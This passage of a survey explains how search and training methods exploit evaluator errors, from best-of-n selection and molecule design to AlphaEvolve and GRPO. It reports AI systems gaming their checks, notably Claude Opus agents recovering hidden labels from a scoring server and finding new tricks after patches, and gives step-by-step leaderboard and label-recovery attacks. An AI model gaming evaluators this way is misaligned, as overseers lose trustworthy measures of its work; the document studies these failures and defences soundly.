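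They argue that this fits practice better, since developers usually train reward models on comparisons and may have no true quality scores to check them against. It also fits how best-of-n works. Multiplying every score by ten changes the mean squared error but not the order of the answers, so the planner makes the same choice.

Kwa and colleagues note that bounded scores prevent the catastrophic outcome of heavy tails in training with a KL penalty. But best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Squeezing them all into the range from 0 to 1 while preserving that order doesn't change which option it picks, even if that option ranked first because of a glitch.

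Leaving out logarithms, Sriraman and Block bound the loss in win rate by

n · δ + (the loss from good answers that n draws are unlikely to include)

There is a proof that no method using the same access can improve on best-of-n, with n set correctly, by more than a logarithmic factor. But a planner that draws too many options can still end up with errors, because the first term of the guarantee, n · δ, grows with n. Here δ is the fraction of pairs that the evaluator misorders. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing once n · δ reaches 1. If the evaluator misorders one pair in ten, that happens at n = 10.

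The two papers are consistent, because an error that is small on one measure can be large on the other. In Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-n, rare answers greatly affect expected quality but barely affect win rate. Sriraman and Block construct cases where the 2025 method does arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. They also note that, in practice, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the 2025 method in either accuracy or the number of samples it needed.

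The right measure for a planner depends on the task. If the robot loading the van picks a plan that breaks every parcel, this adds one loss to a typical plan in the win rate, the same as if it had broken one extra glass. Expected quality also depends on how much the robot breaks, so the pessimistic result from 2025 is more relevant where rare plans can do great damage.

### Picking from the top group

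Sriraman and Block's fix is to draw N options and pick one at random from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. However large N gets, no option is then more than about M times as likely to be picked as it would be in a single random draw. Suppose M is 100 for the evaluator with a glitch in every thousandth option. After 10,000 draws, the top group has 100 options, about ten of them glitches. A random pick from it has an average quality of about 2.4, compared with zero for best-of-10,000. After a million draws, the average is still about 2.4. But the developer has to choose M well, because with M at 1,000 or more, glitches would fill nearly the whole group.

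Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(β · score), with scores rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1. The KL divergence stays below β no matter how many options the planner draws. They find that the softer version reduces the damage from a poor evaluator.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

These repairs limit how strongly the planner selects. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the 2025 method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They instead change the scores, using a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network tends to predict poorly for answers unlike those it has seen, so the planner subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score.

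The test used answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model, with up to n = 512 answers per question. The small network was trained only on data from GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard has a range of other reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| The planner selects by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
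| Reward model's score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the planner did best when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model, so the reward model's scores made its choices worse. On GSM8K with a fixed penalty weight, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the small network predicted the reward model's internal features and 74.9% when it predicted a random network's features.

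Yu and colleagues' proof that the penalty improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified setting where quality is a linear function of the answer. School maths may also favour the penalty, since a correct solution usually looks like other solutions. A planner looking for an unusually good loading order would sometimes have to choose an unfamiliar plan, and the penalty would lower that plan's score. The penalty is also a learned function that the planner optimizes along with the score, and 512 independent draws are a weak test of whether it has errors of its own.

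## What do adaptive searches find when they optimize designs, actions and programs?

A search can find an evaluator's errors without being instructed to cause them. If its only task is to raise a score, an option that the evaluator overrates counts as much as one that deserves its score. Researchers have observed adaptive searches optimizing images, molecules, robot actions, programs and the weights of language models, all without a perturbation budget. Some of the highest-scoring options were worthless, while a few were new mathematical results.

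### Images that look like nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran such a search on image classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). Their evolutionary algorithm, which didn't start from photographs, made random changes to a collection of pictures, read the classifier's confidence in each class, and saved the highest-scoring picture for every class. In fewer than 50 generations, it evolved pictures that a network trained to read handwritten digits classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The researchers checked true quality by looking at the pictures, which resembled television static.

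On an ImageNet classifier, a search that changed pixels independently reached a median confidence of only about 22% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations. A search that drew pictures with small evolved networks, which tend to produce regular patterns, reached about 88% after 5,000 generations. A picture often had one feature of its class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", and nothing else that a person would recognise. As with the squares in Square Attack, using proposals that suited the network mattered more than the number of queries.

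An image classifier has to divide its confidence among the classes it was trained on, so it can't output "none of these". It could spread its confidence evenly over all 1,000 classes, but it wasn't trained to, because every training picture showed one of them. Similarly, a plan evaluator trained only on sensible plans hasn't learned how to score nonsensical ones.

### Molecules and control models

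Drug designers use similar searches. In goal-directed generation, a program designs molecules to maximize a score, which often comes from a model that predicts whether a molecule will act on a particular protein. Making and testing molecules is slow, so researchers need another way to check whether a high score is accurate.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, used separately trained models as the check. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and described it in detail. For each of three proteins, called EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, the 2019 team split a public set of tested molecules at random into two halves and trained three classifiers:

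- an optimization model, trained on the first half, whose score the search tried to raise
- a model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed
- a data control, trained on the other half

All three classifiers were random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each scored a molecule by the share of its trees that predicted the molecule was active. This score is flat except where it jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The team ran three searches ten times each. One edited molecules with a genetic algorithm, another trained a network to write them as text, and the third moved a swarm of candidates towards high scores.

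The optimization score rose throughout the search, but the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one model or of its training data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising, although this requires holding back much of the data to train the control model.

Langevin and colleagues objected that the conclusion depends on the three classifiers agreeing about ordinary molecules with high scores. If they already disagree about those, a gap will appear as soon as a search reaches high scores, even if the molecules it finds are ordinary. Their test compares the generated molecules with molecules that did not come from a search.

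1. Set aside a tenth of the data before training any classifier, and enlarge it tenfold with close chemical variants.
2. For each level of the optimization score, record the range of control scores among these held-out molecules.
3. During a search, use the optimization scores of the generated molecules to predict the range in which their control scores should fall.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual control scores. Scores below the range would mean that the search has found errors beyond the ordinary disagreement.

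On EGFR, the held-out molecules that the optimization model rated highest scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on that model but less than 0.2 on the data control. So if a search produces molecules that score 0.55 on the optimization model and 0.15 on the data control, they are no more suspicious than ordinary molecules with the same optimization score. If they score 0.02 on the data control, and held-out molecules rarely score so low, the search has probably found something peculiar to the optimization model.

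The control scores stayed above the lower limit of the predicted range on all three proteins. Langevin and colleagues also tested another 2019 finding, that the generated molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second. For EGFR and DRD2, the highest-scoring held-out molecules were also strongly biased toward the first half. On new tasks where the classifiers agreed well from the start, the searches didn't make their scores diverge.

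The disagreement is unsurprising given how little data the classifiers had. The EGFR set contains 842 molecules, of which 40 are active. With a tenth set aside and the rest split in half, each classifier had about 18 active molecules to learn from.

But Langevin and colleagues say that the searches may still exploit biases despite this test, and that many of the generated molecules are unstable or impossible to make. The held-out EGFR molecules also don't directly show how the classifiers would disagree about a molecule that scores above 0.6. The controls are themselves weak models, so a low control score is poor evidence that a molecule is inactive.

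Under either reading, the designer gets molecules that are worse than their scores indicate. The readings differ in whether the designer could have known this beforehand. If ordinary disagreement explains the gap, the designer can learn how far to discount a high score by testing on held-out molecules. If the search finds errors that ordinary molecules don't trigger, that test will miss them and the designer will still trust high scores too much.

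Some molecule scores have errors that a chemist can see without a control model. One common practice score is based on how strongly a molecule prefers octanol, an oily alcohol, to water. According to *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021), very long carbon chains score very high on it, although they are unlikely in the training data. Docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, have a similar weakness. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), a search given only a docking score for the protein ClpP produced greasy, carbon-rich molecules. Such molecules tend to bind to many proteins and dissolve poorly, and the paper doesn't regard them as meaningful results. A second copy of the docking program wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it would have given the same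 score.

### Planning inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator is a network that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back in predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions, so the simulator can serve as an evaluator of plans. Small errors can build up along the sequence, and a planner will favour sequences whose errors raise the score.

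The cross-entropy method is a common score-only planner. It draws several hundred action sequences from a normal distribution, scores each one in the simulator, and keeps the best tenth or so. It then fits a new normal distribution to those sequences and draws again. After a few rounds, the distribution narrows around sequences with high predicted reward. A gradient planner instead computes how the predicted reward changes with each action and adjusts all the actions together.

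In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) tried both kinds of planner on the same learned model. They observed that planning with such a model often exploits its inaccuracies, so they trained a second network, on the same experience as the model, to restore corrupted sequences of states and actions. This network's error is larger on unusual sequences, so it can serve as a penalty like the one Yu and colleagues later applied to best-of-n. The penalty improved planning with both methods, which suggests that the sampling planner had also been choosing unrealistic plans, even though it used no gradients.

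Gradients also help less here than on images, because plans are often short. A planner that controls a simulated runner with six motors and looks 25 steps ahead chooses 6 × 25 = 150 numbers, about a thousandth as many as in a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the number of extra queries needed without gradients grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, this planner needs far fewer extra queries than an image attacker when gradients are hidden.

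Many robot planners have a safeguard that drug designers lack: they carry out only the first action of a plan, observe what happens, and plan again. A wrong prediction about the twentieth step then does little harm unless it changes the first action. Comparing predicted and actual reward is also an easy way to measure a plan's true quality, provided that trying the plan is practical.

### Leaky verifiers and new mathematics

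Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for programs. A language model edits a program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and the best programs return to the language model for more editing. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests the system on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several.

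In the usual mode, each program is itself a search. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of evaluations that each take little compute, so an experiment that may need only thousands of calls can check far more candidates.

Georgiev and colleagues report that the system sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the verifier checked a condition, such as being positive, only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Others arose because the evaluation relied partly on cheap, unreliable language models.

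An invented case shows how a check at separate points can fail. Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

is exactly zero at all 101 points, so it passes. At every other point between 0 and 1 it is negative. A finer grid catches this function but not one that oscillates faster. The verifier could close the gap by also requiring a proof that the function's slope never exceeds some limit L in size. With points a distance h apart, the function can then fall at most L·h/2 below the lower of two neighbouring test values, so it is safe if every test value is at least L·h/2.

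Sometimes the best-scoring solutions were valid but trivial, and the researchers had to redesign the verifier to avoid them. They also found that a smoother score could help. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders led to better results in less time than a count of touching pairs. The count doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without touching, so it gives the search little guidance. But the distance score also rewards near misses, which don't solve the problem, so someone still has to check that the final cylinders touch.

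The same system found new Kakeya sets. In the version that Georgiev and colleagues studied, the coordinates of points are whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p, and a Kakeya set must contain a line in every direction. The aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points. The previous best bound had the same two leading terms but left an unspecified term that could grow in proportion to p.

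The evaluator scored each construction by its average size over many large primes, which can't prove that the construction works in general, so the researchers obtained a proof separately. An AI system called Deep Think derived formulas for the sizes of the sets, and the researchers compared these with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

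### Perfect scores from weak tests

Like most planners, Bérczi had no proof to rely on in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on an open problem about singularities, the sharp or crossing points of shapes defined by equations. Geometers try to remove singularities by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To show that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. No such function is known for the four-dimensional case Bérczi studied.

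Bérczi's evaluator simulated a simplified version of the process on a fixed list of singularities. It penalized a candidate function whenever its value did not decrease within an allowed delay. Each candidate could use 26 numerical properties of a singularity. He ran about eleven experiments, which lasted from three hours to two days.

In the first few runs, some candidates cheated by using signals of elapsed time, such as the number of new surfaces the blow-ups had created so far. A function that decreases whenever this number rises will decrease at every step, but it counts steps instead of measuring the singularity. Bérczi then restricted the inputs and added a test to check that identical inputs always give identical outputs.

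Other candidates earned perfect scores because the test cases were too easy or the scoring had a defect. Bérczi added harder cases whenever a function passed too easily, but after one function had passed all 71 cases in the benchmark, he still found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. He extended the benchmark to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and a new search found a function with no violations on any of them. This is stronger evidence than a perfect score on 71 cases, but it is still only a perfect score on a finite set of cases, and Bérczi presents the resulting claims as conjectures.

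Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how often such errors produced the top-scoring program. They examined 600 runs of evolutionary program search, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. Each run lasted 200 steps, so each method produced 8,000 programs per task. They then checked whether the top-scoring programs had done the task, rerunning them when they couldn't tell from the logs.

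| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program had this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data broadcasts | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data broadcasts | A plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
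| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks check that the output is valid before scoring it. For the language-model server, a rule about the success rate excluded the faulty programs from the comparison.

A fault that appears in 3 of 120 runs can still be likely to affect the final program, because developers usually keep the best result from many runs. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending with an exploit that outscores every legitimate program, the chance that 40 runs include at least one is about 64%. The schedule with three transactions scored about five times as high as the best of the independently sampled programs, so a developer choosing by score would have kept it. Once the evolutionary search found the exploit, it also produced many more programs that used it.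 In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

Rerunning a program doesn't always reveal the fault. The broadcast simulator calculated prices from network data that the program itself had submitted, so a program that submitted false data got the same false price every time. Oved and colleagues caught the fault by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

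They also compared evolution with independent sampling, in which a language model writes each program from the task description alone. An evolutionary step used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an independent sample, because its prompt included earlier programs. With equal token budgets and the exploits removed, evolution was ahead by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It was ahead by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on the task of spreading points in a triangle.

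This advantage is much smaller than the one adaptive search had over sampling on the 10,000 switches, probably because a language model's first attempt, unlike a random setting of switches, already uses a great deal of knowledge about programs. The advantage also depends on the model, and averaged 30% on the three non-mathematical tasks with a different language model. That model found no faulty transaction schedules in 118 winning programs. These comparisons concern scores earned without exploits, so they don't show how much faster evolution finds exploits than sampling does.

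### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

A search can also change a language model's weights, usually through reinforcement learning. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the method adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. GRPO computes gradients through the language model but needs only scores from the evaluator, so it is a score-only search with respect to the evaluator's errors.

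Exploiting a faulty evaluator can take very few scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO training runs in which a faulty verifier scored only 320 answers each. The share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. But 56% of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so GRPO mainly had to make existing errors more common.

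Evolution strategies also don't use the language model's gradients. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of NES, which earlier attackers had applied to pixels. At each step they added random noise to all the weights in 30 copies of the model, scored the copies' answers, and moved the original model's weights towards the noise in the higher-scoring copies.

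One experiment trained a language model with 7 billion weights to give shorter answers. The score was the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer. Because it measured only length, the score had an obvious error that a search could find. For the prompt "Name one primary color", "Red" would get the highest possible score, but so would any other three characters.

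Some models trained with GRPO found it and answered with short strings of meaningless symbols. The hacking disappeared when the weight of GRPO's KL penalty, β, was large enough. The evolution strategies showed no hacking even without this penalty. The table gives averages over four runs of 1,000 steps, excluding models that hacked the reward. The reward was evidently rescaled so that higher is better.

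| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategies | Noise size 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategies | Noise size 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

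Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. GRPO adds randomness at every word or symbol, so it has many chances to find a meaningless symbol that scores well and then make it more common. In their version of evolution strategies, each noisy copy always gives its most probable answer, so all the randomness comes from the weights. In effect, the two methods draw their candidates from different distributions.

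The other reason is that evolution strategies maximize an average. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) writes the goal as

max over θ of E[R(θ + σε)]

where θ is the model's weights, R is the score, ε is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. Suppose one setting of the weights scores 1.0 by hacking, but noise breaks the hack in three copies out of four, and those score 0.5. The average is 0.625. An honest setting that scores 0.9 under almost any noise has a higher average, so the search prefers it. This protects only against narrow errors. If the hack survived the noise, it would have the higher average and the search would move towards it. Qiu and colleagues say that their explanation still lacks direct evidence.

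The result about hacking comes from one model, one simple score and four runs per setting. Later studies have challenged other parts of the paper, including its claim that evolution strategies are more accurate than reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same implementation of evolution strategies and found GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, ahead on seven of eight combinations of model and task. Both papers tested Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They report similar accuracies for evolution strategies, 16.8% in 2025 and 15.2% in 2026, but GRPO reached at most 14.5% in 2025 and 37.6% in 2026, so the earlier GRPO runs may have been poorly set up. If so, the hacking comparison could have the same weakness, although Abdi and colleagues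 didn't test hacking.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a result closer to the original. On a newer model with 4 billion weights, 300 steps of evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four of the paper's tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

They were less favourable about KL divergence, which Qiu and colleagues had used as a sign that the model kept its earlier abilities. After training on Countdown alone, evolution strategies had the lower divergence, 0.21 compared with 0.38 for GRPO. But when they trained on several tasks in turn, evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour on other tasks much more than GRPO did. Training on maths shifted its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. After all four tasks, accuracy on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies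 and risen to 78.3% with GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues explain the side effects by showing that most of the movement in the weights is a random walk. With only 30 noisy copies and billions of weights, each update points almost entirely in directions that have nothing to do with the task. Their theory predicts a total movement of

√(α² · d · T / N)

for d weights, T steps, N copies and a step size of α. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, this is about 87, and they measured 87.28. GRPO moved the weights by 1.00 and reached nearly the same accuracy on that task.

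Abdi and colleagues also found that the weights moved about a thousand times as much as under GRPO, and that performance on an older task fell by roughly 10%. They attribute the drop to the movement. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that this explanation remains unverified, because the evidence comes from specific tasks and small training sets, and because large changes to the weights need not change most of what a model does.

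## How much do scores reveal, and does restricting them protect the evaluator?

Many evaluators check options against hidden information, such as the answer key to a test. Each score reveals a little of that information, and a planner can use what it learns to produce an option that scores well without being good. Evaluators' owners have tried returning fewer scores, rounding them, adding noise and falsifying them.

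### One answer at a time

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and a hidden answer key. The attacker submits 1,000 answers and learns that their accuracy is 0.740. The attacker changes the answer to question 17 from "yes" to "no" and submits again. If the accuracy rises to 0.741, the right answer is "no", and if it falls to 0.739, the right answer is "yes". By repeating this for each question, the attacker can recover the whole key in about 1,000 submissions and score 100% without understanding any of the questions.

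Each submission is a query, and its accuracy is the evaluator's score. True quality is how well the attacker's method would do on new questions, where a copied answer key is useless.

A score that adds up separate parts can reveal information about each part. If a plan's score is the sum of fifty penalties, changing something that affects only one of them reveals how much that penalty changed.

### Four hundred sets of random answers

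*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack that doesn't require the attacker to read the questions. It targets leaderboards, which machine-learning competitions use to show each entrant's accuracy on a hidden test set.

1. Submit k sets of random answers and read their scores.
2. Invert every answer in each set that scored below half, so that a set with 49.6% right becomes a set with 50.4% right.
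3. Submit the majority answer to each question.

Suppose there are n = 10,000 questions and k = 400 random sets of answers. A random set gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√10,000, or half a percentage point. The best of the 400 is typically about 2.97 standard deviations above average, at 51.5%.

The vote does better. After the inversions, the average set gets 50.4% right. On any one question, the right answer therefore leads by an average of 3.2 votes out of 400, with a standard deviation of 20. The chance that it leads at all is Φ(3.2/20) = Φ(0.16), or 56.3%, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. In general, the vote's accuracy is about

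Φ(√(2k / πn))

An attacker can improve on this by giving more weight to sets whose scores were further from half. A similar method, averaging random options weighted by their scores, worked well on the evaluator with 10,000 switches.

| Method | Accuracy after 400 submissions | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single random set | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| Correcting one answer at a time | 52.0% | 100% |
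| Majority vote | 56.3% | 78.8% |
| Weighted vote | 57.9% | 84.1% |

All of these methods would get 50% on new questions, so everything above 50% is evaluator error.

### How often can one test set be reused?

If the attacker fixes all k submissions in advance, the scores stay fairly honest. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one submission's accuracy on n questions differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For k submissions, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most k times as large. So with probability 1 − δ, every score is within

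√(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

of the truth. For 400 submissions, 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, this is 2.2 percentage points, and doubling the number of submissions hardly changes it.

The majority vote was off by 6.3 points because the attacker chose it after seeing the other scores. The 400 random sets were fixed in advance, so the majority vote was the only adaptive submission, and it was enough to break the limit.

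Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, prove a bound that allows for adaptive choices. It works by counting what the attacker could possibly learn. Suppose each query returns one of two answers, such as "above half" or "below half". Then k queries have at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. An attacker with a fixed method, including fixed random numbers, reaches one final submission for each sequence. In principle, someone could write down all 2ᵏ of these before the first query, so the limit for fixed submissions applies with 2ᵏ in place of k:

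√((k · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With k = 400, this is 11.9 points. The majority vote requires only this kind of feedback, namely which sets scored above half, so it gets more than half of what any attack could reliably get from 400 such answers.

With k submissions and n test examples, the possible error grows with √(log k / n) when the submissions are fixed and with √(k / n) when they are adaptive. For the same possible error, doubling the test set doubles the number of adaptive submissions allowed but squares the number of fixed ones. Exact scores weaken the guarantee further. With 10,001 possible values per score instead of two, the bound for 400 queries rises to 43 points, which is close to no guarantee.

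### Agents that saw only a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues give a recent example of what capable agents do with scores. The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 that could write code, run experiments and share results with each other. Their task was to find good ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

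The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct training labels − weak model's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' computers. The agents could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR each time. In five days, or about 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

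The agents also found the trick with question 17. They picked the five test items their predictions were least certain about, tried both labels for each while leaving the other predictions alone, and saw which label gave the higher PGR. In an extreme case of another trick, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed, picked the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation of models.

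Knowing five labels would raise accuracy on a 1,000-item test by at most half a percentage point, and probably by about half that, since an uncertain guess between two labels is already right about half the time. Choosing among random seeds, a form of best-of-n, could raise the score more. The best of 100 seeds scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average seed, partly through luck that won't carry over to new data.

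Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much. Wen and colleagues report that caps suppressed these tricks only at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. A cap of ten would also limit the leaderboard attack, since a majority vote of ten random sets of answers scores only about 51% on 10,000 questions.

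Restricting the scores would not have stopped every trick, either. On a coding task where the model had to predict whether programs were correct, the agents wrote tests and ran the programs. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to patch the environment.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the company detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, for example by running the programs or always choosing the most common answer to a maths problem. Picking a lucky seed is harder to distinguish from ordinary tuning, so the PGR of 0.97 may still be somewhat inflated.

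Tests on new datasets give a better idea of how much of the agents' gains were real. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to maths and coding, keeping the methods fixed but allowing some tuning of the settings. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the best result from the human-tuned methods. The second idea reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the strong model was much weaker at coding.

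The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the best method may not have been tested at this scale. The agents had found more than leaked labels and lucky seeds, but their scores on the original task were a poor guide to how well an idea would work elsewhere.

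### Fewer queries and rounder numbers

A cap on queries protects an image classifier only if it is lower than the number an attack needs. Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per picture, a tenth of the usual limit. Square Attack still succeeded on 99.5% of pictures against an undefended ResNet-50 and on 97.9% against a vision transformer. A cap of 1,000 would protect better against targeted attacks, where Square Attack needed a median of 2,859 queries. An attacker could get around a cap by opening more accounts.

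Rounding the reported score doesn't stop an attacker from recovering labels. If the test with 1,000 questions reports accuracy to the nearest whole percent, changing one answer moves the true score by 0.001, which usually doesn't show. But the attacker can find a rounding edge, much as a label-only attacker finds the decision boundary, by changing answers one at a time until the reported score drops from 74% to 73%. The true score is then 0.734. Changing another answer either raises it to 0.735, which rounds to 74%, or lowers it to 0.733, which still rounds to 73%, so each query reveals a label. In a typical case, finding the edge took a few dozen queries at most.

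Rounding can even help the majority vote. With 10,000 questions, about 68% of the random sets are now reported as scoring 50%, and the attacker discards them. That leaves about 127 sets with reported scores of 49% or 51%. Their majority vote gets 56.8% right, up from 56.3% without rounding, because the discarded sets were so close to half that they added more noise than information.

Rounding scores to the nearest 5% would stop this version of the attack, since random sets almost never score above 52.5% or below 47.5%. An attacker with a real model could still start from a score near a rounding threshold, for example by changing some of the model's answers until the reported score drops, and then try random changes from there.

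### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt counter the leaderboard attack with a rule they call the Ladder. The leaderboard keeps the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the leaderboard reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

With a margin of one point, the 400 random sets reveal almost nothing. The first gets a reported score of 50%. Eventually, another scores above 51% and becomes the new best. After that, a set would need more than 52%, four standard deviations above average, so the reported score probably won't change again. The other sets all get the same response, so the attacker can't tell which of them to invert.

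The rule also has a guarantee against cleverer attacks, based on counting sequences of answers. With a margin of η, the reported score can improve at most 1/η times. A full record of the feedback only has to state when each improvement came and what the new score was. The number of possible records is therefore at most about (k/η)^(1/η), which grows far more slowly with k than 2ᵏ does. With the best choice of margin, the error in the best reported score is at most proportional to

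(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 10,000 questions, this quantity is about 0.12 after 400 submissions and 0.13 after a million. Both guarantees are weak, even before multiplying by the constant, but an attacker gains very little by continuing. The drawback is that honest entrants no longer learn about small improvements. An attacker with many accounts can also start over with each one, unless the owner keeps a single record for all of them.

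### Noise and random rescaling

Adding noise to a leaderboard score means an attacker needs many more submissions to learn a single label. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, an attacker who already knows the starting accuracy needs about 270 repeats to identify one label from a score change of 0.001 with 95% confidence. Noise has less effect on the majority vote. On the test with 10,000 questions, noise with a standard deviation of half a percentage point lowers the vote's accuracy from 56.3% to 54.5%, and the attacker can make up the difference by submitting 800 random sets instead of 400.

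For image classifiers, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add the noise to the picture before the classifier sees it. An attacker who compares the current picture x with a changed picture x + μu then sees the difference

S(x + μu + νv₁) − S(x + νv₂)

where u is the attacker's direction, v₁ and v₂ are fresh random noise, and μ and ν set the sizes of the attacker's step and the defender's noise. The defence works best when ν is large compared with μ, because most of the difference then comes from the noise.

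The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. Against a classifier of small images, NES almost never failed when its steps were as large as the noise. But larger steps also make the gradient estimates less accurate. On ImageNet, increasing NES's step size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

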